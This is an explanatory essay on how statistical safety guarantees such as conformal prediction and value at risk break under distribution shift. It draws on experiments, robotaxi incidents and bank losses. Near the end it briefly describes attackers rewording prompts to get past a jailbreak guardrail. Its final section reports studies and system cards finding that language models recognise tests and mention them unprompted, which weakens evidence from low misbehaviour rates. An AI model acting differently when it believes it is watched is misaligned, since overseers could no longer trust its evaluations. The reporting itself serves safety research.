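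The best defence of the radius is that people can argue about it. Ben-David and colleagues want assumptions that an expert in the field can judge, and "at most one trip in 1,000 will be unlike anything in the tests" nearly meets that standard. A council officer who knows that forty glass shelters are due to be installed on the main shopping street can say that the figure is too low. If the assumption were simply that nothing will change, the officer would have no figure to dispute. A Wasserstein radius of 0.3 between camera images is a poor choice by this standard, since hardly anyone could say whether it is large or small.

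Experience can also show that a radius is too small. If 12 of the first 1,000 winter trips pass a glass shelter, the claim of one new trip in 1,000 is almost certainly false. Confirming a radius is harder, because even 3,000 winter trips with no new ones would support a limit of only 0.1% on the share of new trips. By then the makers could count winter collisions directly and wouldn't need the radius. It is most useful before deployment, when it rests on judgment, and that judgment has to account for any changes the robots will cause.

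The stricter the guarantee, the better the judgment must be. To promise a failure rate of 2% after certifying 1%, the makers only have to be right that new and dangerous situations will make up less than about 1% of trips, which someone who knows the city might reasonably defend. To promise two in a million after certifying one in a million, they have to rule out anything new and dangerous that happens more than once in a million trips. At that level, choosing the radius requires nearly as much knowledge of the world as the model it was supposed to replace.

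## How much did guarantees lose in experiments?

The bounds on lost coverage give the largest loss that a change of a given size could cause. To measure the actual loss, researchers compute a guarantee under one condition, then test it under another where they know the right answers. For example, the robot's makers could calculate the circles around pedestrians from summer encounters, then count the misses in January. In the experiments below, a guarantee of 90% coverage sometimes held, but in other cases actual coverage fell to as low as 12%.

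### Damaged photographs and unfamiliar steel

The clearest example of losses growing with the size of a change comes from image recognition. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) aimed for 90% coverage on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, and then tested copies with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog and noise. Average coverage was 78.7% at the mildest level, 58.7% at the middle level and 29.8% at the worst. By the additive bound, the 60-point loss at the worst level implies a total variation distance of at least 0.6 between the old and new scores.

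A user could not have seen this from the prediction sets, which held an average of 2.7 labels at the mildest level and 3.3 at the worst. At the worst level, 90% coverage would have required about 339 labels.

The same thing happened with the strength of steel in *SteelAgent* (2026). Intervals designed for 90% coverage contained the true strength for 91.0% of a random test sample, but for only 37.6% when the test data came from a source that was absent from the calibration data. The intervals' average width was nearly the same in both tests. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern across seven datasets, with coverage holding without a shift, falling slightly under a mild one and falling sharply under a hard one.

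*C-GRPO* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When a language model calibrated for 88% coverage on school mathematics was tested on questions from other fields, including very hard science questions, coverage always stayed above the theoretical lower bound. But this is a weak test because the bound already subtracts the total variation distance, so if the distance were 0.5, coverage of 40% would pass.

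Correia and Louizos also estimate the lost coverage without the new labels. A classifier scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This limits how far the true scores can have moved, and therefore the average loss of coverage over all possible targets. The limit is consistent with the impossibility results for unlabelled data because it is loose enough to allow for the worst possible labels.

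They then reweight the old images to make this limit as small as possible. Their best version replaces the lowest and highest scores with two less extreme guesses, which usually bracket the true score but aren't guaranteed to. With 300 unlabelled images from the new condition, it raised coverage at the worst level of damage from 29.8% to 84.0%, but the average set grew from 3.3 labels to 266, making it much less informative about each photograph. Correia and Louizos warn that the correction can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift.

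### Patients at other hospitals

In medical experiments, the loss of coverage ranged from mild to severe. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests five models that predict whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. On test patients from the original dataset, four models met the 90% coverage target and the fifth reached 80%. On patients from a different hospital database, coverage for all five fell to between 21% and 25%, while random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time.

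The paper correctly attributes the collapse to differences between the two groups of patients, "not a failure of the conformal method itself". Even so, a doctor who had relied on the 90% would have been misled.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, found much smaller coverage shortfalls in predictions of death in intensive care. They compared patients with and without a particular measurement on record. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage for the group with lower coverage fell short of the 90% target by 3 to 4 points on average at new hospitals, and by 6 to 8 points in new care units of a single hospital.

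The tests across hospitals may have done better because their calibration data was more varied. Each one set its threshold using data from about eight hospitals, while each test across units used data from one unit. The difference may also arise because care units specialize in different illnesses.

These figures may understate the problem at individual hospitals, because errors in opposite directions cancel when hospitals are combined. For example, if coverage for a group is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another, and both have the same number of patients from that group, the combined coverage is 90%.

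Even a change in how common each diagnosis is can break a guarantee. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), researchers resampled their test images to change the mix of diagnoses, and coverage fell below the promised level. The method covered some diagnoses better than others, so average coverage fell when the poorly covered ones became more common.

### One pandemic, eight different losses

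How much coverage is lost depends on the model as well as on the change in the data. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained classifiers for eight prediction tasks on supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on data from February to July, and tested them on later data. Although all eight tasks went through the same months of the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points for predicting the sales office and by 77.1 for predicting payment terms.

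Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in every task, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the size of the loss. Losses tended to be larger when a model relied heavily on one input. A pedestrian forecaster that relied mainly on which way people are facing could be vulnerable for the same reason, since winter hoods would hide their faces. One exception was the sales-office model, which got 43% of its predictive weight from one input and lost almost nothing. The link was also much weaker for other kinds of model, such as neural networks.

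Lee found that the tasks that failed worst relied on transaction numbers. These numbers change over time even without a pandemic, so the pandemic may not explain the largest losses.

### The same questions with different scores

A guarantee can fail even when the questions don't change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to four open language models and calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage while each model worked alone. They then added invented messages from six peer models. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. When the peers gave mixed answers, or all gave the right one, coverage rose to 93–95%.

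A prediction set keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the probability of the right option fell, often below the cutoff. In one run, the right answer dropped out of the set for 19.8% of questions and entered it for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

Reweighting can't fix this, because each question is exactly as common as before. If the peers' messages count as part of the input, the input has changed, but reweighting still fails because the calibration data contain no examples of the new kind of input.

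The effect of unanimously wrong peers varied greatly by model. With a separate cutoff for each model, coverage was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen and Gemma started with almost the same average probability for the right answer, about 0.76, but the wrong peers lowered it by 0.75 for Qwen and by only 0.15 for Gemma.

The average also hid a larger loss. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, its overall coverage under unanimous wrong peers was 75.7%. In a low-confidence group that made up a tenth of the questions, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. (The group is small, and this figure varied widely between random splits of the data.)

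Some systems act on their own when the set contains one answer and ask a person when it contains more. Hu and Su examined the questions where wrong peers had changed a right answer to a wrong one. For 12% of these, the combined predictor's set contained only the wrong answer, so such a system would have acted on it without asking a person. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the share was 71%.

Recalibrating with the wrong peers present restored 90% coverage but increased the average set size from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. At a target of 99%, coverage did not fall, because the sets already included nearly every option.

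### Does lost coverage cause collisions?

*When Environments Shift* measures lost coverage and collisions in a simulation where a robot drives along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles representing pedestrians. The robot plans around conformal regions that should contain both obstacles throughout the run with 90% probability. The researchers calibrated the regions on one range of speeds and destinations, then raised the speeds slightly and moved the destinations step by step over ten test environments.

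A loss of coverage doesn't necessarily cause an equal loss of safety. With standard regions, a robot that planned its whole route at the start collided often. A robot that replanned at every step had fewer collisions, even where coverage had dropped, because it could correct its course when a forecast was wrong.

Robust regions, which add a margin for the shift, met the 90% guarantee in all ten environments with almost no collisions. To build them, the researchers trained a model to generate artificial forecasting errors for the current conditions, then added an allowance for the model's own inaccuracy. They trained it on every second environment, so four of the five unseen environments lay between two it had trained on. They also used data from shifted conditions to set the allowance. The experiment shows that a margin of about the right size works, but the makers would have to choose theirs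 before having any data from the changed city.

### When the target is out of reach

Some guarantees fail under a shift because the system was never accurate enough to meet them. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studied language models on structured tasks, such as picking out names in a text or answering factual questions. The system withholds answers below a confidence threshold, and the certificate limits the average error among the rest. Without a shift, Kotte's strongest method issued 409 certificates over five random splits of the data, and only one failed its test.

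Kotte then set thresholds for a 10% error limit on one dataset and applied them to another, for example moving from news articles to social media. The error exceeded 10% in 14 of 16 cases. In the other two, the system withheld nearly everything.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model is wrong on 24% of questions and the limit is 10%. If it answers a share $p$ of the questions, its wrong answers can make up at most $0.10p$ of the total. Even if every withheld answer is wrong, they add only $1-p$. Together these must account for all the errors, so

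$$0.24 \le 0.10p + (1-p).$$

The model must therefore withhold answers to at least 15.6% of the questions. In general, a model with error rate $\mu$ must withhold at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of its answers to meet an error limit $\alpha < \mu$, however good its confidence scores are.

In the 16 transfers, the models' error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%, so they had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of their answers to keep the error rate on the rest to 10%. Kotte could certify almost none of these tasks at that 10% limit even on the original data, so the figure of 14 in 16 overstates the effect of the shift alone.

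Smaller changes also caused failures. When Kotte calibrated on the earlier part of a dataset and tested on the later part, 15 of 25 settings exceeded their limit. Adjusting the threshold as results came in reduced these failures to one of 25, but it didn't reduce the 14 failures in transfers between datasets. A stricter monitor had no failures in those transfers, but it needs the correct answer even for outputs it withholds.

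### Promised and observed figures

| Study | System | What changed | Promised | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correia and Louizos | Image classifier | Damage to photographs: mildest, middle and worst level | 90% coverage | 78.7%, 58.7% and 29.8% |
| Correia and Louizos | Wildlife photo classifier | Natural differences between old and new photographs | 90% coverage | 79.6% |
| *SteelAgent* | Steel strength predictor | Data from a new source | 90% coverage | 37.6% |
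| *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* | Five kidney disease models | Patients from another database | 90% coverage | 21–25% |
| You and colleagues | Intensive care death predictors | New hospitals; new care units | 90% coverage | Worse group off by 3–4 points; by 6–8 points |
| Lee | Eight supply-chain classifiers | Later months of the pandemic | 90% coverage | Losses of 0.1 to 77.1 points |
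| Hu and Su | Four language models | Peers who all give the same wrong answer | 90% coverage | 73.9% |
| Hu and Su | The same four models | Peers with mixed or correct answers | 90% coverage | 93–95% |
| *When Environments Shift* | Simulated robot planner | Speeds and destinations of obstacles | 90% coverage and safety | Standard regions failed; robust regions met the target |
| Kotte | Language models on structured tasks | A new dataset | At most 10% error | Above 10% in 14 of 16 cases |

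### What the experiments can't show

In every row, the researchers chose the change, or chose afterwards to study it, and they had examples with known answers. None of these changes is a novel event in the full sense. When a dog is photographed in fog, for example, the correct label is still on the list. If a photograph showed an animal that wasn't on the list, even a set with all 1,000 labels would miss it. Lee's study comes closest, since the pandemic wasn't planned as an experiment, but its classifiers still chose from fixed lists of answers.

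The largest loss in the table is only the largest that these researchers found, and a different change could remove all coverage. The average loss in the table is not a good guide to a typical loss either, because researchers testing a remedy for lost coverage have a reason to pick changes that cause it.

Another missing figure is how often each change will happen. These experiments measure only the damage a change does, and the makers need both figures to predict the loss in use. Hu and Su's 73.9% coverage applies when the peers are wrong about every question. If the peers were unanimously wrong about one question in 100, and absent otherwise, overall coverage would be about 89.8%.

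Most of the tests also start from a 90% guarantee, which allows one miss in ten. A few hundred examples are enough to reveal a fall from 90% to 74%, but the robot's collision limit is a hundred times stricter than that one-in-ten miss rate. If its true collision rate doubled from one in 1,000 trips to two in 1,000, the makers would expect six collisions in 3,000 winter trips instead of three. Even at the old rate, the chance of six or more would be about 8%, so after an experiment of that size the makers could easily be unsure whether the rate had changed.

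## What have unforeseen events done to systems with good records?

Systems in ordinary use face unplanned changes, unlike in those experiments, where researchers chose each change and measured its effect. The resulting harm may be of a kind that the system's record doesn't count. Driverless taxis are the closest real equivalent to the delivery robot, and one company's record is far longer than 3,000 trips.

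### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
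| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

These figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers, and about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,024. Waymo calculates its 95% confidence intervals with an exact method for counts. For these totals, that method gives 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes and 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, so chance can't explain the difference from human drivers. IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers.

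Waymo's record has limits. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a significant comparison, which is consistent with RAND's mileage estimate. None of its cities gets much snow. A Waymo car that stops in the road adds to the crash count only if something hits it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but its cars sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but requests arrived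 faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars blocked traffic.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator more detail. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them in ordinary traffic, and over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Requests surged at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. (SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.)

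*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. None of these delays counts as a crash, so a safety record based only on crashes would not include them.

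Waymo described the outage as a novel challenge. SFMTA replied that widespread power cuts will happen, whatever companies call them, and that regulators should require plans for them. Both descriptions are reasonable, because dark signals were familiar but having hundreds of cars that might all need help at once was new. There was an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same emergency line five times without getting an effective response.

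### Why the miles are not separate trials

The cars did well that day when measured per signal, and the failure came from the queue for remote help. Even if all 63 retrievals took place at dark signals, the cars crossed more than 100 signals for each retrieval.

Suppose the remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour and normally receive 100, so nearly every car gets a quick answer. If a blackout raises requests to 400 an hour, the backlog grows by 100 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 20 minutes. The cars drive no worse than before, but the delay depends on how many of them need help at once, and miles driven on ordinary days can't measure that.

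For this kind of failure, each blackout is one trial, so the effective sample size is the number of blackouts. If Waymo had come through three comparable blackouts without trouble, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of trouble in the next one would still be 63%.

Adding cars to collect more miles can make the problem worse. The estimated crash rate becomes more precise, but more cars end up in the same queue. This is why SFMTA asks for emergency requirements that grow with the size of the fleet.

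Waymo has since changed its system so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Cars can then cross dark junctions without asking for help, a Waymo director told city supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should help in the next blackout, but other events can also stop many cars at once. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*).

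Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. The demand is fair because an earthquake could block roads and cut off communication with remote staff, as well as knock out traffic signals.

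### What the Cruise car misjudged

The power cut overwhelmed a fleet whose individual cars mostly worked as designed, but an earlier accident in the same city involved a fault in a car's software. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her about three seconds later, stopped very briefly, then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

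Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and one from the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian either, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without finding out what the car had hit.

The software tracked the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan struck her, but didn't predict that she might land in the self-driving car's lane. It then tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled. Just before the impact, the self-driving car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. This gave the software a poor estimate of her position, so it classified a frontal collision as a side collision.

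Because the software mistook a frontal collision with a pedestrian for a side collision, the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place and the car moved off. The software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs under the car but never identified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

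Cruise called this its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. That may overstate how good the record was, since NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. But even a clean record over that distance would have been weak evidence against this defect. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of driving five million miles without one is between 61% and 95%. By the 3/n rule, five million miles without such a collision only support an upper limit of one in about 1.7 million miles.

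All 950 units of the driverless system had the same defect. If one copy of a program makes an unusual mistake, we can usually infer that the other copies would make it in the same situation, which we can't infer about 949 other human drivers when one driver makes a mistake. California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

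### When bank losses broke their limits

Banks have long used a method very close to conformal prediction to limit their daily trading losses. *Value at risk* is a loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. To estimate it by *historical simulation*, the bank calculates how much its current holdings would lose under each past day's market movements. With 499 past days, it can use the fifth largest loss as the 99% limit. As in conformal prediction, the days must be exchangeable, but the returns can follow any distribution.

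Christophe Pérignon and Daniel Smith (2010), in *The Level and Quality of Value-at-Risk Disclosure by Commercial Banks*, found that historical simulation was by far the most popular method among the banks they studied, and that its limits contained very little information about how much future trading revenues would vary.

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was a severe test of value at risk. In *An Evaluation of Bank Measures for Market Risk Before, During and After the Financial Crisis* (2017), Federal Reserve economists James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń compared large banks' daily limits with their trading results. Before and after the crisis, losses exceeded the limits less often than the stated rate. During the crisis, losses exceeded them more often than the stated rate, and the breaches came in clusters.

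A simple calculation shows how historical simulation can produce this pattern. Suppose daily returns follow a normal distribution and their typical size suddenly doubles. Losses then exceed the old 99% limit on about 12% of days. The bank updates its records daily, adding the newest day and dropping the oldest. After 50 trading days, most of the records still come from the calm period, so losses exceed the updated limit on about 8% of days. After 250 days the rate is still about 2%. Over those 250 days, the bank should expect about 13 breaches instead of 2.5, with half of them in the first 75 days.

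After the market calms down, the volatile days remain in the records and keep the limit high, so breaches almost stop. Banks may also have had other reasons for setting cautious limits, but this delay alone would make the limits too low at the start of a crisis and too high after it.

The Basel Committee's international banking rules compare a bank's 99% limit with its results over about 250 days. Five or more breaches can raise the capital the bank must hold, and ten or more put its model in the "red zone". If breaches were independent and occurred on 1% of days, the chance of ten or more would be about one in 4,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation for 13. The test identifies a faulty model only after the bank has taken the losses.

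O'Brien and Szerszeń also tested models that adjust quickly when markets become more volatile. These had fewer breaches during the crisis, and the breaches did not cluster. But these models assume that volatility changes in a particular pattern, so the improvement came from adding a partial model of the market.

### How much weight should these cases carry?

All three cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a new situation leads to harm. Most new situations probably cause no harm. In San Francisco, Waymo reported no notable problems at unlit traffic lights during the first hours of the power cut, although firefighters had to move one of its cars near the burning substation at about 2:20 pm. Waymo reduced its fleet before the storm that flooded the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, and later paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay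 Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists two cars with problems, one blocking a junction and one disabled.

Waymo keeps its advantage over human drivers even when the power cut is counted. A 40-minute wait for an ambulance can be fatal, but Waymo's figures imply about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It would take many evenings like that one to outweigh the difference. The power cut also caused trouble of its own. SFMTA notes that the large majority of emergency calls that day didn't involve driverless cars, and that it is hard to separate the cars' effect from that of the power cut.

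A bank can keep its promised breach rate on average even if every breach comes in the same year. If losses exceed its limit on none of 1,250 trading days and then on 13 of the next 250, the overall rate is 0.87%, below the promised 1%. The bank could truthfully report that its limit had worked as stated over those six years, though its reserves may have been under the most strain in the last one.

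### Failures with a shared cause

In each case, one cause could produce many failures. The blackout sent requests from many cars to the same staff, the Cruise defect was in every copy of the software, and a rise in volatility made one breach after another more likely. The Cruise accident fits less closely because it was a single collision, but the same poor tracking caused the software to misidentify the direction of the impact and then lose track of the pedestrian under the car.

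A shared cause can make many systems fail at once, even when the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose a fleet has 829 robots, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck each day. If they get stuck independently, the fleet will average less than one stuck robot a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in 50 million. If a shared cause instead makes all of them get stuck together on one day in 1,000, each robot's failure rate is unchanged. But a small recovery team can deal with one stuck robot a day, while 829 at once could block much of a city.

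The council therefore needs to know what the robots all depend on, as well as how often each one fails. If they share a map, phone network and remote staff, the makers should test what happens when each of these fails for the whole fleet.

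## What if the certified system changes its own environment?

A system can change its own surroundings, which can also change through outside events such as power cuts and market crashes. Suppose the delivery robot always yields to pedestrians. Few people know this during the tests, so someone steps out in front of it on only 2% of trips. It fails to stop in time on one in 50 of those trips, which gives a collision rate of 0.04%. No collisions occur in the 3,000 test trips, so the makers certify a limit of 0.1%, which is correct at the time. A year later the whole city knows that the robot yields, and people step out on 20% of trips. The robot still fails to stop in time on one in 50 of those trips, so the collision rate is now 0.4%, four times the certified limit.

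Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this kind of feedback its usual name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction or decision is *performative* if deploying it changes the data. Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution of trips once people have adjusted to a robot with settings $\theta$, and let $\ell(Z;\theta)$ be the loss on trip $Z$. The council cares about the *performative risk*,

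$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

The settings appear twice because they determine both how the robot handles a trip and what kind of trips it gets. The 3,000 test trips measured only the first effect, since people had not yet adjusted. The AI judges certified by Lamb and colleagues have the same problem, because a judge that blocks attacks gives attackers a reason to change their prompts.

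### Retraining until the data settle

The usual response is to collect data under the current system, choose the best system for those data, deploy it and repeat. Suppose people cut in closer when the robot leaves more room, so that the best clearance for data collected at $x$ metres is $0.5+0.5x$. Starting from 2 metres, the makers would move to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and approach 1 metre, where the best clearance is the one the robot already uses. If people reacted more strongly and the best clearance were $0.5+1.2x$, the sequence would be 2, 2.9, 3.98, and the clearance would keep growing with each round.

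Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, one choice is clearly best and the others get steadily worse with distance from it) and the distribution changes little enough when the settings change. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

Retraining can settle on a result that is stable but bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it converges on the choice with the highest performative risk. Each round takes people's current behaviour as given, so the makers never find out whether people would learn to keep out of the way of a robot that yielded slightly less often.

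In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han apply the same loop to the scenario approach. They look for a design that is the best of all those that meet the permitted failure rate $\varepsilon$ in the environment that this design itself creates:

1. Deploy the current design $x_t$ and draw independent scenarios from the environment it produces.
2. Find the best design that works in all of them, $x_{t+1}$.
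3. Deploy $x_{t+1}$ and repeat, slowly increasing the number of scenarios.

The designs converge with probability one if a constant $K$ is below 1. $K$ bounds how far the best design can move when the deployed design moves by one unit, so it is 0.5 in the first clearance example and 1.2 in the second. Above all, a low $K$ requires the decision to affect the distribution only weakly. It also helps if one design is clearly best and some design always meets the limit by a margin.

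The method is attractive mainly because the makers don't have to model how people react. But $K<1$ is an assumption about how people react, and one round of data can't confirm it.

Before convergence, the scenario bound covers the new design only in the environment that the previous design produced. If the makers start with a clearance of 0.5 metres, the data call for 0.75, but once the robot leaves 0.75 metres, people's behaviour calls for 0.875. Every design is one step behind. (Starting from 2 metres, the errors are all on the safe side.) Zhu and Han also assume that a design's failure rate changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the deployed design. This implies an interim limit of

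$$\varepsilon + L\,\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $L$ is 10 percentage points per metre per second, increasing the robot's top speed by 0.2 metres per second would raise the limit to 3%.

Small changes therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly. A launch is a large change even if the software stays the same, because people learn how the robots behave much faster from a fleet that makes 5,000 trips a day than from a few test robots. The makers could expand in stages and count again at each one, but they would have to wait for people's habits to adjust, since data from the first week would mostly reflect the old habits.

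Zhu and Han illustrate their method with a guardrail that blocks attempts to trick a language model into harmful answers. Attackers reword the blocked prompts, defenders retrain the guardrail on the new ones, and in a simulation both settled into a stable pattern. But the simulated attackers follow a formula that, as printed, moves their prompts deeper into the region the guardrail blocks, which makes them easier to catch. The simulation shows that the loop can settle, but it is weak evidence about real attackers, who can also invent new tricks.

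### Margins that allow for a reaction

Conformal prediction has the same circularity. The robot's route depends on the size of the circle around each pedestrian, but the route may also affect how far each pedestrian strays from the forecast.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a radius they assume is large enough to be safe. They run the resulting plan many times and calculate the conformal threshold $q$ from the forecasting errors. Before switching to a new plan, they add a margin proportional to the change in the plan. They assume everyone's motion is Lipschitz continuous, which means a change in the plan can alter other people's paths by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change.

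The new plan depends on the new radius, so they have to solve for both together. Let $\kappa$ be the most that the forecasting errors can grow per metre of change in the radius. If $q$ is below the current radius $r$, the new radius is

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

With a current radius of 2 metres, a threshold of 0.8 metres and $\kappa$ of 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres. The 24 centimetres above the threshold allow for people's reaction to the new plan. The formula requires $\kappa$ to be below 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ to be below one third.

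In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this method kept coverage at its 90% target while the radius shrank. When the researchers recalculated the threshold each time without the extra margin, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds, then recovered. The set-up suggests that coverage fell because a large radius keeps the car far away, so the pedestrian barely reacts and the small errors lead to a small radius. The car then passes close by, and the pedestrian moves aside by more than that radius allows. Missed coverage doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car.

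A second test flew one drone among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, and coverage stayed above 90%. Every method stayed safe, even the one without the extra margin, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. The convergence proof didn't apply because $\kappa$ was 0.6, but the radius still settled.

The Lipschitz assumption is doubtful for people on a pavement. Crossing is a yes-or-no decision, so a slightly slower robot could lead someone to step out instead of waiting, changing their path by metres. The method also assumes that people react to a given plan in the same way in every round. It can therefore cover pedestrians who swerve as the robot approaches, but not pedestrians who gradually learn that it always yields.

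The assumption is easier to defend when the other agents are robots on the same team. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, assume a known limit on how much each team's errors can grow when its safety margins change. In one simulation, six drones, some light and some heavy, carry a load together. Cherenson and Panagou derive the limit from the controller's settings and the largest force errors they allow, then confirm that it holds in paired simulations. After five rounds of 500 missions, with each mission treated as one trial, coverage was 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. They could calculate the limit because they had equations for the whole team, but the delivery robot's makers have no such equations for pedestrians.

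People can also respond to a predictor on purpose, as loan applicants do when they change their details to get a better credit score. In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) ask developers to list the possible responses in advance. For each past case, the method uses the worst nonconformity score that any listed response could produce, so coverage holds for all of them at once. If people respond in some other way, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between that response and the closest one listed. This distance can be 1, its maximum, even when the mismatch is slight, unless the listed responses include some randomness. The method also assumes that the response doesn't alter the outcome being predicted, so the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who responds to a robot by stepping in front of it.

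### Models that recognize a test

Language models can react to the test itself. To measure whether they can tell tests from real use, researchers show them transcripts of both and ask which is which. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 among nine leading models in 2025, and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents. Its own scores for 12 models range from 0.76 to 0.89, with the newest model scoring highest in each of the three closed-source families.

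These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, but not whether they think about tests unprompted or act on the thought. Some of the difference may also come from the tasks, since the tests included many short quiz questions and the real transcripts included many coding sessions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead of asking them. In all six models studied, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

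Developers' 2026 reports show that models often recognise, unprompted, that they are being tested. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic also notes that Mythos 5's awareness doesn't always appear in its written reasoning.

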